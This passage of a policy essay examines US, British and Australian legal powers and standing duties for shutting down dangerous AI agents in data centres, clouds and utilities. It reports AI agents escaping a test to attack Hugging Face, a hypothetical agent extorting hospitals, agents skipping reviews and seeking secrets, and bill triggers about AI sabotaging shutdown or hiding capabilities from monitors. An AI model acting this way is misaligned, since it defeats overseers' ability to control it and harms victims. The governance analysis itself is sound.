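Electricity law is one possible source of authority for a shutdown order. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity during a shortage or similar emergency. The January order on data centres' backup generators relied on it. Congress wrote the section to keep electricity flowing, so using it to cut off one customer because of what its computers were doing would require a very broad reading of "delivery".

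Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, comes closer. Once the President declares a grid security emergency in writing, the Energy Secretary can issue orders, without notice or a hearing, to companies that own, operate or use critical parts of the high-voltage grid. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it. But the emergency must involve a threat to the grid itself, such as a malicious electronic attack on its control systems. An AI agent that extorted money from hospitals would not qualify, but one that had broken into a utility's control room might, if a court accepted that an attack can be malicious when no person intended it.

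Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close any facility for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. This probably includes the fibre lines and exchanges that carry internet traffic. For radio, a proclaimed national emergency is enough. An AI agent that no foreign state controls is hard to describe as a threat of war, so to stop one, the President could probably shut down a data centre's wireless links but not its cables, which carry nearly all of its traffic.

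Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can make companies put government orders ahead of their other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The President could use it to reserve a cloud provider's computers for analysing an attack. He might also try to allocate computing away from a dangerous system, but that would stretch a law about supplying the government to cover cutting off a private customer.

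The Act is better suited to gathering information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require developers to report on their most powerful models and companies to disclose large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Emergency economic powers come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The President must declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. These powers can reach infrastructure firms directly, as in January 2021, when President Trump used them to authorise restrictions on foreigners who use American cloud accounts for malicious hacking. The powers would not reach an American cloud customer running an American AI agent. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that they are an even weaker basis for the June order than export law,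 partly because Congress has excluded "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

#### Going to court

A judge can order a machine shut down without a declared emergency. In March 2011 Microsoft used an order from a federal court in Seattle against the unknown operators of Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent billions of spam emails. US marshals accompanied Microsoft's staff to hosting companies in several cities, where they removed the servers that controlled the network. No one had to show that the hosting companies had done anything wrong.

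If waiting would cause irreparable harm, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. It binds the tenant and anyone who knowingly works with the tenant. Under *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), a judge can also require an uninvolved company to help carry out a court order. A private applicant normally has to post a bond, which can pay the tenant's losses if the order proves unjustified.

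Proving a case is harder, because someone has to trace the attack to particular cabinets and identify a legal wrong. Federal anti-hacking law generally requires intentional access, and the firm in the Brown case has no such intent. Its defence would weaken if it kept the agent running after the victims told it about the intrusions.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), to give the government an express power to order an AI system shut down. The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others online, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

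Read literally, the revenue test exempts a new model in its first year. Fable 5, for example, went on sale in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year and could close that gap.

Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these things had happened:

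- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; or
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last trigger requires no harm. An AI office assistant that ignored its instructions and booked the wrong flights would arguably meet it, though the order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. In writing its rules, the department must consider a graduated scale of measures, from slowing a system or disabling one capability to suspending the system and then shutting it down. It must also consider moving dependent operations to a backup, and the risk that a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

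A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell users how the order affected them. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Penalties for violating the emergency provisions could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

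#### Which incidents and firms it covers

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in and the June shutdown, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". The bill probably would not have covered either case. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped the test environment, but an unreleased model would still not meet the bill's revenue requirement. In the June case, officials worried that people would misuse Fable 5, not that it would escape its developer's control, and none of the bill's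 triggers clearly covers misuse.

The bill would bind few infrastructure firms. A cloud provider might qualify if it resold access to a developer's model and earned enough from it, as Amazon might with Claude. The same provider would have no duties when it only rented machines to a customer running its own model. Colocation operators and utilities don't operate or offer models, so the Secretary could not give them orders. In the Brown case, the firm running the agent is too small to be covered, so the government would still have to ask a court to stop it. Britain and Australia have gone further towards regulating data centres.

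#### The critics and the sponsors

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He thinks they would more likely misuse it, and he raises free-speech concerns about any government kill switch for an information technology. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum on safety instead of competing to do better, and warns that American developers could fall behind foreign ones that the law does not bind.

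In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026), Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars. He replies that it doesn't slow down model development and only requires that somebody can shut down a finished model if it has a dangerous flaw. He accepts that the bill does not cover open-weight models. His reply addresses harm to innovation but not speed or misuse.

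The Hugging Face case supports Thierer's point about speed, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after it was over. An order could help more against an attack lasting several weeks, like the one in the Brown case, if the bill covered a company that could stop it.

An opinion piece in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, calls a compulsory kill switch a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. Unlike the chip, which gave the government its own access, the bill leaves the shutdown controls with the company. A developer that runs its own model can already turn it off, so the bill would add less risk than the comparison suggests.

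In late November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which a sponsor would have to introduce it again. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Lieu will join the House leadership and Democrats will control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

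A rival bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the National Security Agency up to 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model before releasing it. Review at that stage would suit concerns like those about Fable 5 better than an order to withdraw a model that people already depend on.

### Protecting firms that obey

H.R. 9917 gives a company no immunity for obeying an order. If customers sued, the company would have to rely on its contracts and on general contract law, which usually excuses a company when a government order prevents it from performing.

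That excuse is less certain when a company stops more than the order requires. Lutnick's letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans. An American customer could have argued that Anthropic chose to cut off its service, and Anthropic would have answered that it had no other way to comply in time. A colocation operator could face the same argument if an order named one tenant and the only switch controlled a whole row of cabinets.

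Section 707 of the Defense Production Act offers much stronger protection. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A firm can therefore obey an order without first settling whether it is legal. The word "indirectly" would also help an operator that had to cut off a neighbouring tenant to comply.

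In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had given military work priority during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could rely on Section 707 of the Defense Production Act even where officials had made only informal requests. For AI shutdowns, such a rule would encourage officials to telephone instead of issuing an order that somebody could review. Immunity should require a written order, which an official can send in minutes.

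Section 707 also blocks claims without paying anyone's losses. Companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under compulsory contracts settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, and then asked the government to reimburse the companies. The Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) because the section provides immunity, not reimbursement. The existing powers vary widely on both points.

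| Power | Protection for a firm that obeys | Provision for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Environmental violations only | Regulators can set payments between the parties affected |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Violations of the Act and environmental law, except through gross negligence | Utilities can recover reasonable costs |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Carriers that obey an order to give some traffic priority | Compensation if the government uses or controls a facility |
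| Defense Production Act | Damages and penalties, even if the order was invalid | None under section 707 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Acts in good faith under the law | No general compensation |
| H.R. 9917 | None | None |

An immunity clause for AI shutdowns could follow section 707 but not cover careless mistakes. It would protect an operator that had to cut off a neighbouring cabinet because the two share a circuit, but an operator that misread the order and disconnected the wrong tenant should still be liable.

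### Shutting down before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property without due process of law, which normally requires a hearing first. Emergencies are an old exception. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials decided that poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and stopped the warehouse's business when the company refused to hand the poultry over. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because bad food might make people ill in the meantime. The owner could sue afterwards and try to prove that the poultry had been wholesome.

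*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) applied the exception to a modern statute. Federal inspectors had to stop a coal mine at once if a violation created an immediate danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld this power because it served an urgent purpose, the statute set reasonably specific criteria, and mine operators could get a prompt review. Operators could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. An order lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing.

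This reasoning would fit well with shutting down an AI agent that was breaking into hospitals. It also explains why *Sokol*, the California telephone case, came out differently, since illegal betting rarely puts lives at risk while a tribunal considers the evidence.

H.R. 9917 would be easier to challenge than the mining law. It requires that an incident has occurred but not that any danger remains, so the Secretary could order a shutdown two weeks after the developer had fixed the fault. By then there would be little reason to skip a hearing. Officials could also deny a company's request by not answering it. Judicial review might make up for some of this if the appeals court acted quickly. Requiring officials to find an immediate danger, and setting an expiry date for every order, would bring the bill much closer to the law the Supreme Court upheld.

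Customers who lose service should also be able to seek review. Under the bill, only the company that receives the order can petition the Secretary or use the bill's route to the appeals court. If Congress extended the power to data centres, an operator might have little reason to contest an order against one tenant, especially if it had immunity for obeying. The tenant would have much more at stake, and better evidence about whether its system was dangerous.

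### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but two wartime cases suggest a shutdown order usually would not count as a taking. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their workers would move to mines producing metals needed for the war. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not occupied or used the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), by contrast, the government had to compensate a company whose coal mine it had taken over to prevent a strike.

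An order to turn off a tenant's machines resembles the gold-mine order. The tenant would have a stronger claim if officials took over its servers and ran their own defensive software on them. For other restrictions, courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A six-hour stoppage to prevent an attack would rarely count as a taking under that test. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking.

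A negligence claim against the government would probably also fail, because federal law bars most claims over officials' policy judgments. If the firm that carried out the order had immunity too, a tenant shut down by mistake would have nobody left to sue. Congress could address this by extending the compensation fund for private false alarms to cover mistaken government orders, and paying those claims with public money.

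## Standing duties for data centres, clouds and utilities

An emergency order is useful only if the firm that receives it can carry it out. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest American stockbrokers, could not stop its own software. A technician had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, where obsolete code began sending unwanted stock orders when the market opened. Staff had no written procedure for such an emergency. They guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades and lost over $460 million, according to the SEC's order against the company.

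A data-centre operator that must cut off one tenant at two in the morning has a harder job than Knight, which owned the servers it wanted to stop. The operator needs an accurate list of the tenant's cabinets, circuits and network cables, someone in the building who is allowed to touch them, and a way to check that the order is genuine. If the list is out of date, the operator may disconnect the wrong customer or miss a cable, giving the agent time to copy itself elsewhere.

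Legislatures can impose four duties to prevent this, and they often impose one without the others:

- *Ability to shut down.* The firm keeps the equipment, records and staff it needs to cut off a particular customer, and tests that they work.
- *Monitoring and reporting.* The firm watches for signs of danger and tells an authority about serious incidents.
- *Exercises.* The firm rehearses an emergency with everyone who would have to take part, including officials.
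- *Obedience.* The firm carries out a lawful direction.

Exercises are the easiest of these to neglect. Written evidence on Britain's cyber security bill, published by UK Parliament, describes organisations that hold certificates and detailed response plans but have never tested the plans from end to end. They had not practised under the conditions of a real emergency, with systems down, suppliers unreachable and managers short of time.

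### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 comes closest to combining the four duties. Part 3A, added in 2021, lets the government direct private firms during a serious cyber incident. The Act covers eleven sectors, among them energy, health care, communications, and data storage or processing, which includes cloud providers and colocation data centres.

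A data centre is "critical" under the Act if its operator knowingly uses it mainly to serve a government, or to hold important data for another critical business, such as a hospital or a power company. A site that rents space only to games studios would not qualify. Under Part 3A, the incident must affect a critical asset, but the minister can then authorise directions about that asset or any other asset in the eleven sectors. If an agent running in a Sydney colocation hall attacked a large hospital, the hospital would be the critical asset, and the minister could authorise directions to the colocation operator even if its own systems were working normally.

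Before using any of the powers, the minister must be satisfied that an incident is under way, is imminent or has happened. There must be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system that could deal with the incident effectively. Each of the three kinds of measure also has its own conditions.

| Measure | What the government can do | Further conditions |
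|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | Make a firm hand over information about the incident | The information is likely to help the response |
| Action direction | Make a firm do, or stop doing, a specified thing | The firm is unwilling or unable to respond adequately; the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible |
| Intervention request | Have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, act on the firm's computers itself | An action direction would not be enough; the prime minister and the defence minister agree |

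The minister must normally consult the firm before authorising either of the last two measures, unless the delay would defeat the purpose. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue a new one. Ignoring an action direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

In 2024 the Australian parliament extended the first two measures to serious incidents other than cyberattacks. Although the change was not about AI, in an AI emergency officials could now tell a data centre to disconnect an agent without first proving that the agent's unintended behaviour counts as a cyber incident. They would still have to prove this before sending in the Signals Directorate.

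The Act protects a firm and its staff from claims for damages over anything they do in good faith to comply with an action direction. This protection would probably cover unavoidable harm to a neighbouring tenant, but a mistaken disconnection is less clearly covered, since the direction never required it. The Act does not set up a fund for customers who lose business. It also excludes Part 3A decisions from review under Australia's main judicial review statute, so anyone challenging one must rely on the courts' constitutional powers.

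The attacks in the Brown case would probably meet the test of serious harm because of their scale, but an attack on one clinic probably would not. If the colocation operator agreed to cut off the tenant as soon as officials called, the minister would have no ground for an action direction, and the operator would not get the immunity that comes with one. A cautious operator might therefore refuse until it received a formal direction, which would slow the response.

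The Act's preparation duties are narrower than its power to give directions. Operators of critical data centres must have a written risk-management programme and report any incident with a significant impact within 12 hours. For the most important systems, which the government designates privately, officials can also demand a response plan and an exercise. Operators of sites that are not critical have none of these duties, although they can receive an action direction. The Act does not expressly require any data centre to keep a tested way of isolating one tenant. Because an action direction must be technically feasible, the government may be unable to order an operator to isolate a tenant if the operator has never built the means to do so.

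There appears to be no public record of the powers being used. Supporters can take this to mean that ministers treat the powers as a last resort, or that firms cooperate because the powers exist. It also means nobody knows how long a direction would take to reach a data centre and take effect.

### Britain's cyber bill

Britain is about to bring data centres under its cyber security rules for the first time. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill amends 2018 regulations that already cover cloud computing and sectors such as energy, water and health. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it will apply to data centres whose computing equipment is rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the site only for its own needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, will supervise them. About eight racks of Nvidia's densest recent systems would reach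 the 1-megawatt threshold, so most commercial sites that could host a powerful agent should be covered, even if the agent itself uses only a few racks.

Data-centre operators would have to report a qualifying incident within 24 hours of learning about it and give a fuller account within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would send the reports to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, then inform customers who were probably affected. These duties protect data centres from attack and failure. In the Brown case, the data centre is working normally and the attack comes from it, so the operator might have nothing to report.

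Part 4 of the bill lets the Secretary of State give regulated firms binding directions for national security purposes. Firms that disobey can be fined up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government proposed further measures for essential services, which could include a ban on buying from risky suppliers. A minister could probably use Part 4 to make a data centre disconnect an agent that threatened the power grid. But the bill does not mention this use, and a direction would not help much if the operator had never practised isolating a tenant.

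#### Sobel's clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to fill both gaps with new clause 12, or NC12, which he wrote with the help of the campaign group ControlAI, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it. Its text, in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

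- somebody or something had compromised a relevant network or information system;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not it was acting autonomously; and
- the result was a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

The clause covers all four duties to some extent. Regulations would have to make data-centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders, and run regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on what had happened and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it could resume operations. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

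Its definitions would not cover the Brown case. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A popular chatbot or a model that hospitals rely on would meet that test. But if a firm runs an agent privately and the agent attacks hospitals, the firm has not made it available to them, so the attack would not count as an emergency under the clause.

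The clause also makes it a crime to neglect the preparations but, read literally, does not make it a crime to refuse a shutdown order. Ministers might be able to close that gap in the regulations. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Under the clause, though, officials would give written notice of action they had already taken, and the promised route to the High Court applies when they step in to enforce the duties, not when the minister first orders a shutdown. An operator could still ask for ordinary judicial review. Sobel's clause does not give firms immunity for obeying, though the High Court could order compensation.

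The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

#### The Lords amendment and the government's reply

In August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version, printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It would extend the preparation duties to companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for neglecting them. It would also change the definition of an emergency to cover any AI system "operating from data centres", including the agent in the Brown case.

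The minister's shutdown power would still cover only data centres and AI systems deployed on a substantial scale. To stop a private agent, the minister would have to use the power over data centres and argue that a power to close a whole building includes a power to close one row of cabinets. A court might well accept this, since the narrower order does less harm, but the clause would be better if it explicitly allowed partial closures.

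Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure, according to IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government resisted, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as Mondaq reported. A British order cannot stop a model running in Virginia, and closing a large site would cut off many businesses that had done nothing wrong. But the amendment was aimed at emergencies involving catastrophic risk, and most of its duties concern preparation. In its reply, the government did not explain why an operator in London should not have to be ready to disconnect a dangerous system in its own building.

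By September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October the government said it would explore strengthening the bill and look at how firms could report near misses (incidents that almost caused harm). HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

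A week later the government tabled an amendment about AI incidents, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Miller, an employee of the security company HelmGuard, writes in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the amendment lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees a much wider power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. She objects that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. Neither commentator describes a power to shut anything down.

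Miller mainly complains that firms would report near misses only voluntarily. His company found its own agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from live systems. Its defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident to report. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records that Ben Spencer, a Conservative spokesman, had proposed in February that incident reports should identify new kinds of AI failure, including failures whose effects a firm had prevented. Such reports could warn other data centres about an agent before it did serious damage.

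The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. If the bill passes in roughly this form, British data centres will have to report incidents and obey national security directions, but the AI clause will not require them to keep a tested way of shutting down an AI system.

### Three American rules

No American law imposes all four duties on infrastructure firms, though a vetoed bill, a state electricity law and a financial regulation each contain useful parts.

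#### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 to regulate developers of the largest AI models, and one section dealt with the companies that rent them computers. It covered operators of clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ calculations a second, which takes tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

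- collect the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment;
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- record the internet addresses from which the customer connected, and the times;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request; and
- be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

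The last item is the clearest requirement any American legislature has passed for cloud providers to maintain a shutdown capability. But the bill had no rule on when a provider must use that capability, so the provider would have decided. The requirement also would not have applied in the Brown case, because the tenant uses far too little computing power.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of their use, and might give the public a false sense of security. The following year he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but imposes no duties on operators of computing clusters.

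#### Texas's SB 6

Texas passed SB 6 in 2025, as its grid operator faced many requests to connect data centres. The law applies to new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. Before one of them connects, its utility must set up a procedure, and install any equipment needed, to cut the customer's demand when the grid operator orders utilities to disconnect load in an emergency. The law treats data centres much like other large customers and exempts some critical industrial loads, though the press called it a kill switch law.

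SB 6 shows that a legislature can require disconnection equipment before a site opens, when it is cheap to install. A breaker that a utility can open remotely costs very little next to a data centre worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But the law allows its use only during an electricity shortage. If an AI agent attacked hospitals when power was plentiful, the utility would have the equipment but no authority under SB 6 to use it. Even if the utility did cut the power, backup generators would probably keep the computers running.

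#### The market access rule

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block dangerous orders without waiting for an official. It ended some brokers' practice of letting clients' trading programs send unchecked orders straight to the stock exchanges under the broker's name. A broker must now have automatic controls that reject orders that exceed a client's credit limit, are plainly mistaken in price or size, or duplicate earlier ones. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so that a client cannot switch them off. It must also review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

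A cloud provider stands in a similar position between its customers' software and everyone that software might harm. The provider could set automatic limits on how many outside systems an account contacts in an hour, or how many new credentials it creates, and hold any excess until a person approved it. The analogy is weaker when it comes to detection, because a computer can recognise a trade that is a thousand times too large from its price and size, while a fake invoice may look normal. Hard limits would therefore suit fast, conspicuous attacks better than the slow extortion in the Brown case.

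The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight's software went wrong. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

### Cloud providers as regulators' partners

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues made the fullest case for giving cloud providers standing duties in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that providers could help governments regulate advanced AI as banks help them fight money laundering, by knowing their customers and reporting suspicious activity. They proposed four roles:

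- As *securers*, providers would protect models and data centres from theft and sabotage.
- As *record keepers*, they would keep information about who uses large amounts of computing and, in broad terms, what for.
- As *verifiers*, they would check customers' claims, for example that a model took no more computing to train than its developer reported.
- As *enforcers*, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

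The paper relies on providers already collecting much of the information these roles need, such as billing records and the usage patterns that distinguish training from ordinary use. There are also few large providers, so a government could supervise a handful of companies instead of thousands of customers.

This works better against developers secretly training very large models, the problem the paper addresses, than against finished agents. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for months is hard to hide from the company that rents them out, whereas a finished agent on a few leased machines looks like any other model in service. The provider in the Brown case could act as an enforcer by cutting the tenant off, but it could not tell from its records when to do so.

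The US government took up parts of the idea and then largely dropped them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In September it proposed requiring regular reports on the largest models and computing clusters. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025. SB 1047 had also been vetoed, so providers mostly continued to set their own policies on record keeping and verification for AI.

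### Cost

A realistic shutdown test interrupts the service that data centres are paid to keep running. A contract with 99.99% guaranteed availability allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, and an operator that cut off every tenant once could use that up in a single test. The operator can instead cut off an empty cabinet wired like the others, check its records against the actual cables, and disconnect real tenants only during maintenance they have agreed to.

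Isolating one tenant is harder at older sites. If several tenants share a power circuit or a network switch, the operator may have to rewire the hall first. Texas avoided this expense by applying SB 6 only to customers that connect after 2025. A law on AI shutdowns could likewise require only new sites to be able to cut power to a single tenant. Existing sites would have to be able to isolate a tenant's network connections, which is usually cheaper and does less damage than cutting power. Britain's threshold of 1 megawatt spares the smallest operators but leaves some possible hosts with no duty.

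### A switch that attackers could use

Security is a more serious objection, because anyone who seizes a shutdown mechanism can use it. In December 2015 hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. They used remote controls that the distributors had installed for their own use. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into telephone companies and copied information from the systems that the companies maintain, as the law requires, for court-ordered wiretaps.

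British MPs raised a related fear in the debate on Sobel's clause. The chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). He was warning about hidden switches under foreign control, but a switch required by the British government would also attract foreign hackers.

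The risk depends mostly on who or what operates the switch. If a minister could disconnect data centres from a computer in London, one successful break-in might shut down many sites at once. Under the amendments by Sobel and Clement-Jones, the secure channel could instead carry an order to the operator's staff, who would then act. An attacker would have to forge the order and fool the staff, who could check it by calling a known number. The delay of a few minutes is worth accepting to remove a single point of failure. A legislature should therefore require operators to be able to isolate a tenant, but should not give officials direct control of the equipment.

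The operator should also keep the shutdown switch off the networks that tenants can reach. Otherwise a capable agent could disable the switch before anyone used it, or use it against the companies defending themselves from the agent. For a colocation site, the safest design may be a labelled breaker and a person with a key.

### Monitoring customers

The more monitoring can find, the more it intrudes on customers. A provider that only counts chips and measures traffic learns little about its customers' business, but it would probably miss the agent in the Brown case. To catch that agent from the inside, the provider would have to read the invoices the agent sent or examine what the agent's programs were doing. The same inspection would expose patients' records, lawyers' files and unpublished research belonging to thousands of innocent customers. Cloud providers that build their own AI models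 would also see their competitors' work.

Even the milder records can reveal secrets. A rival who knew the size and timing of a training run could infer when a developer was about to release a model, so a central register of such runs would be worth stealing. SB 1047 would have let cluster operators take reasonable steps to avoid collecting personal information they did not need, but any provider required to keep records for seven years also has to keep them secure for that long.

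The law could instead require providers to collect victims' complaints and act on them at any hour, as their contracts already allow. Providers would find many of the same attacks with much less intrusion, because they would look inside a customer's systems only when complaints matched traffic records they already held. This approach cannot warn anyone before the first victims notice, and it fails if the agent hides where its attacks come from. It still seems a better starting point than a general duty to inspect customers.

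### Doing the minimum

Knight's unconnected $2 million limit shows how a firm can appear to have a safety control that does nothing. Data centres could similarly respond to a standing duty by writing a shutdown plan, filing it with the regulator and never testing it. Adam Thierer criticised the American kill switch bill because he thought companies would do only what the law required. His criticism applies more strongly to a duty that mainly requires documents.

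Regulators can make minimal compliance much less of a problem by requiring a specific result. A rule might require an operator to isolate any tenant an inspector picks, within 30 minutes of receiving a genuine order, and to prove it can do so in unannounced drills twice a year. The drills could use a dummy tenant so that no customer loses service. A firm that did only what the rule required would still be able to shut down an agent.

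A regulator could include false orders in some drills to check that staff verify them, as companies do when they send employees fake phishing emails. But a drill cannot test whether an operator would recognise a real emergency or act without an order. An operator that passes every drill could still wait for an order while a hospital phones to ask for help, unless the law also requires it to respond to credible complaints.

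## Whether unelected firms may hold this power

A data-centre operator that has practised cutting off one tenant can also cut off the wrong tenant faster. Nobody elected the operator's managers, and a patient whose clinic loses its records may never have heard of them. The objection to leaving such a switch in private hands has four steps:

1. A shutdown can impose grave costs on people who never agreed to it.
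2. Whoever holds power of that kind should answer to the people it affects.
3. Infrastructure firms do not answer to those people.
4. So infrastructure firms should not hold the power.

A firm that runs machines will always be physically able to switch them off, so the law can only limit when it does so. Taken literally, the conclusion that unelected firms may not hold this power would forbid a firm to suspend an AI system without an order from a judge or an official, much as California once decided for telephone lines. An operator would then have to keep an attacker's machines running until the order came. A milder conclusion, that firms may hold the power only if they answer for how they use it, has much smaller drawbacks and follows more easily from the premises.

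### Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, has used a power like this and said publicly that he should not have it. Cloudflare routes websites' traffic through its own network to speed the sites up and protect them from attackers who flood them with junk traffic. In August 2017, a man drove his car into a crowd after a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed a woman. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website that used Cloudflare, mocked her. GoDaddy and Google refused to serve the site, and on 16 August Cloudflare dropped it too.

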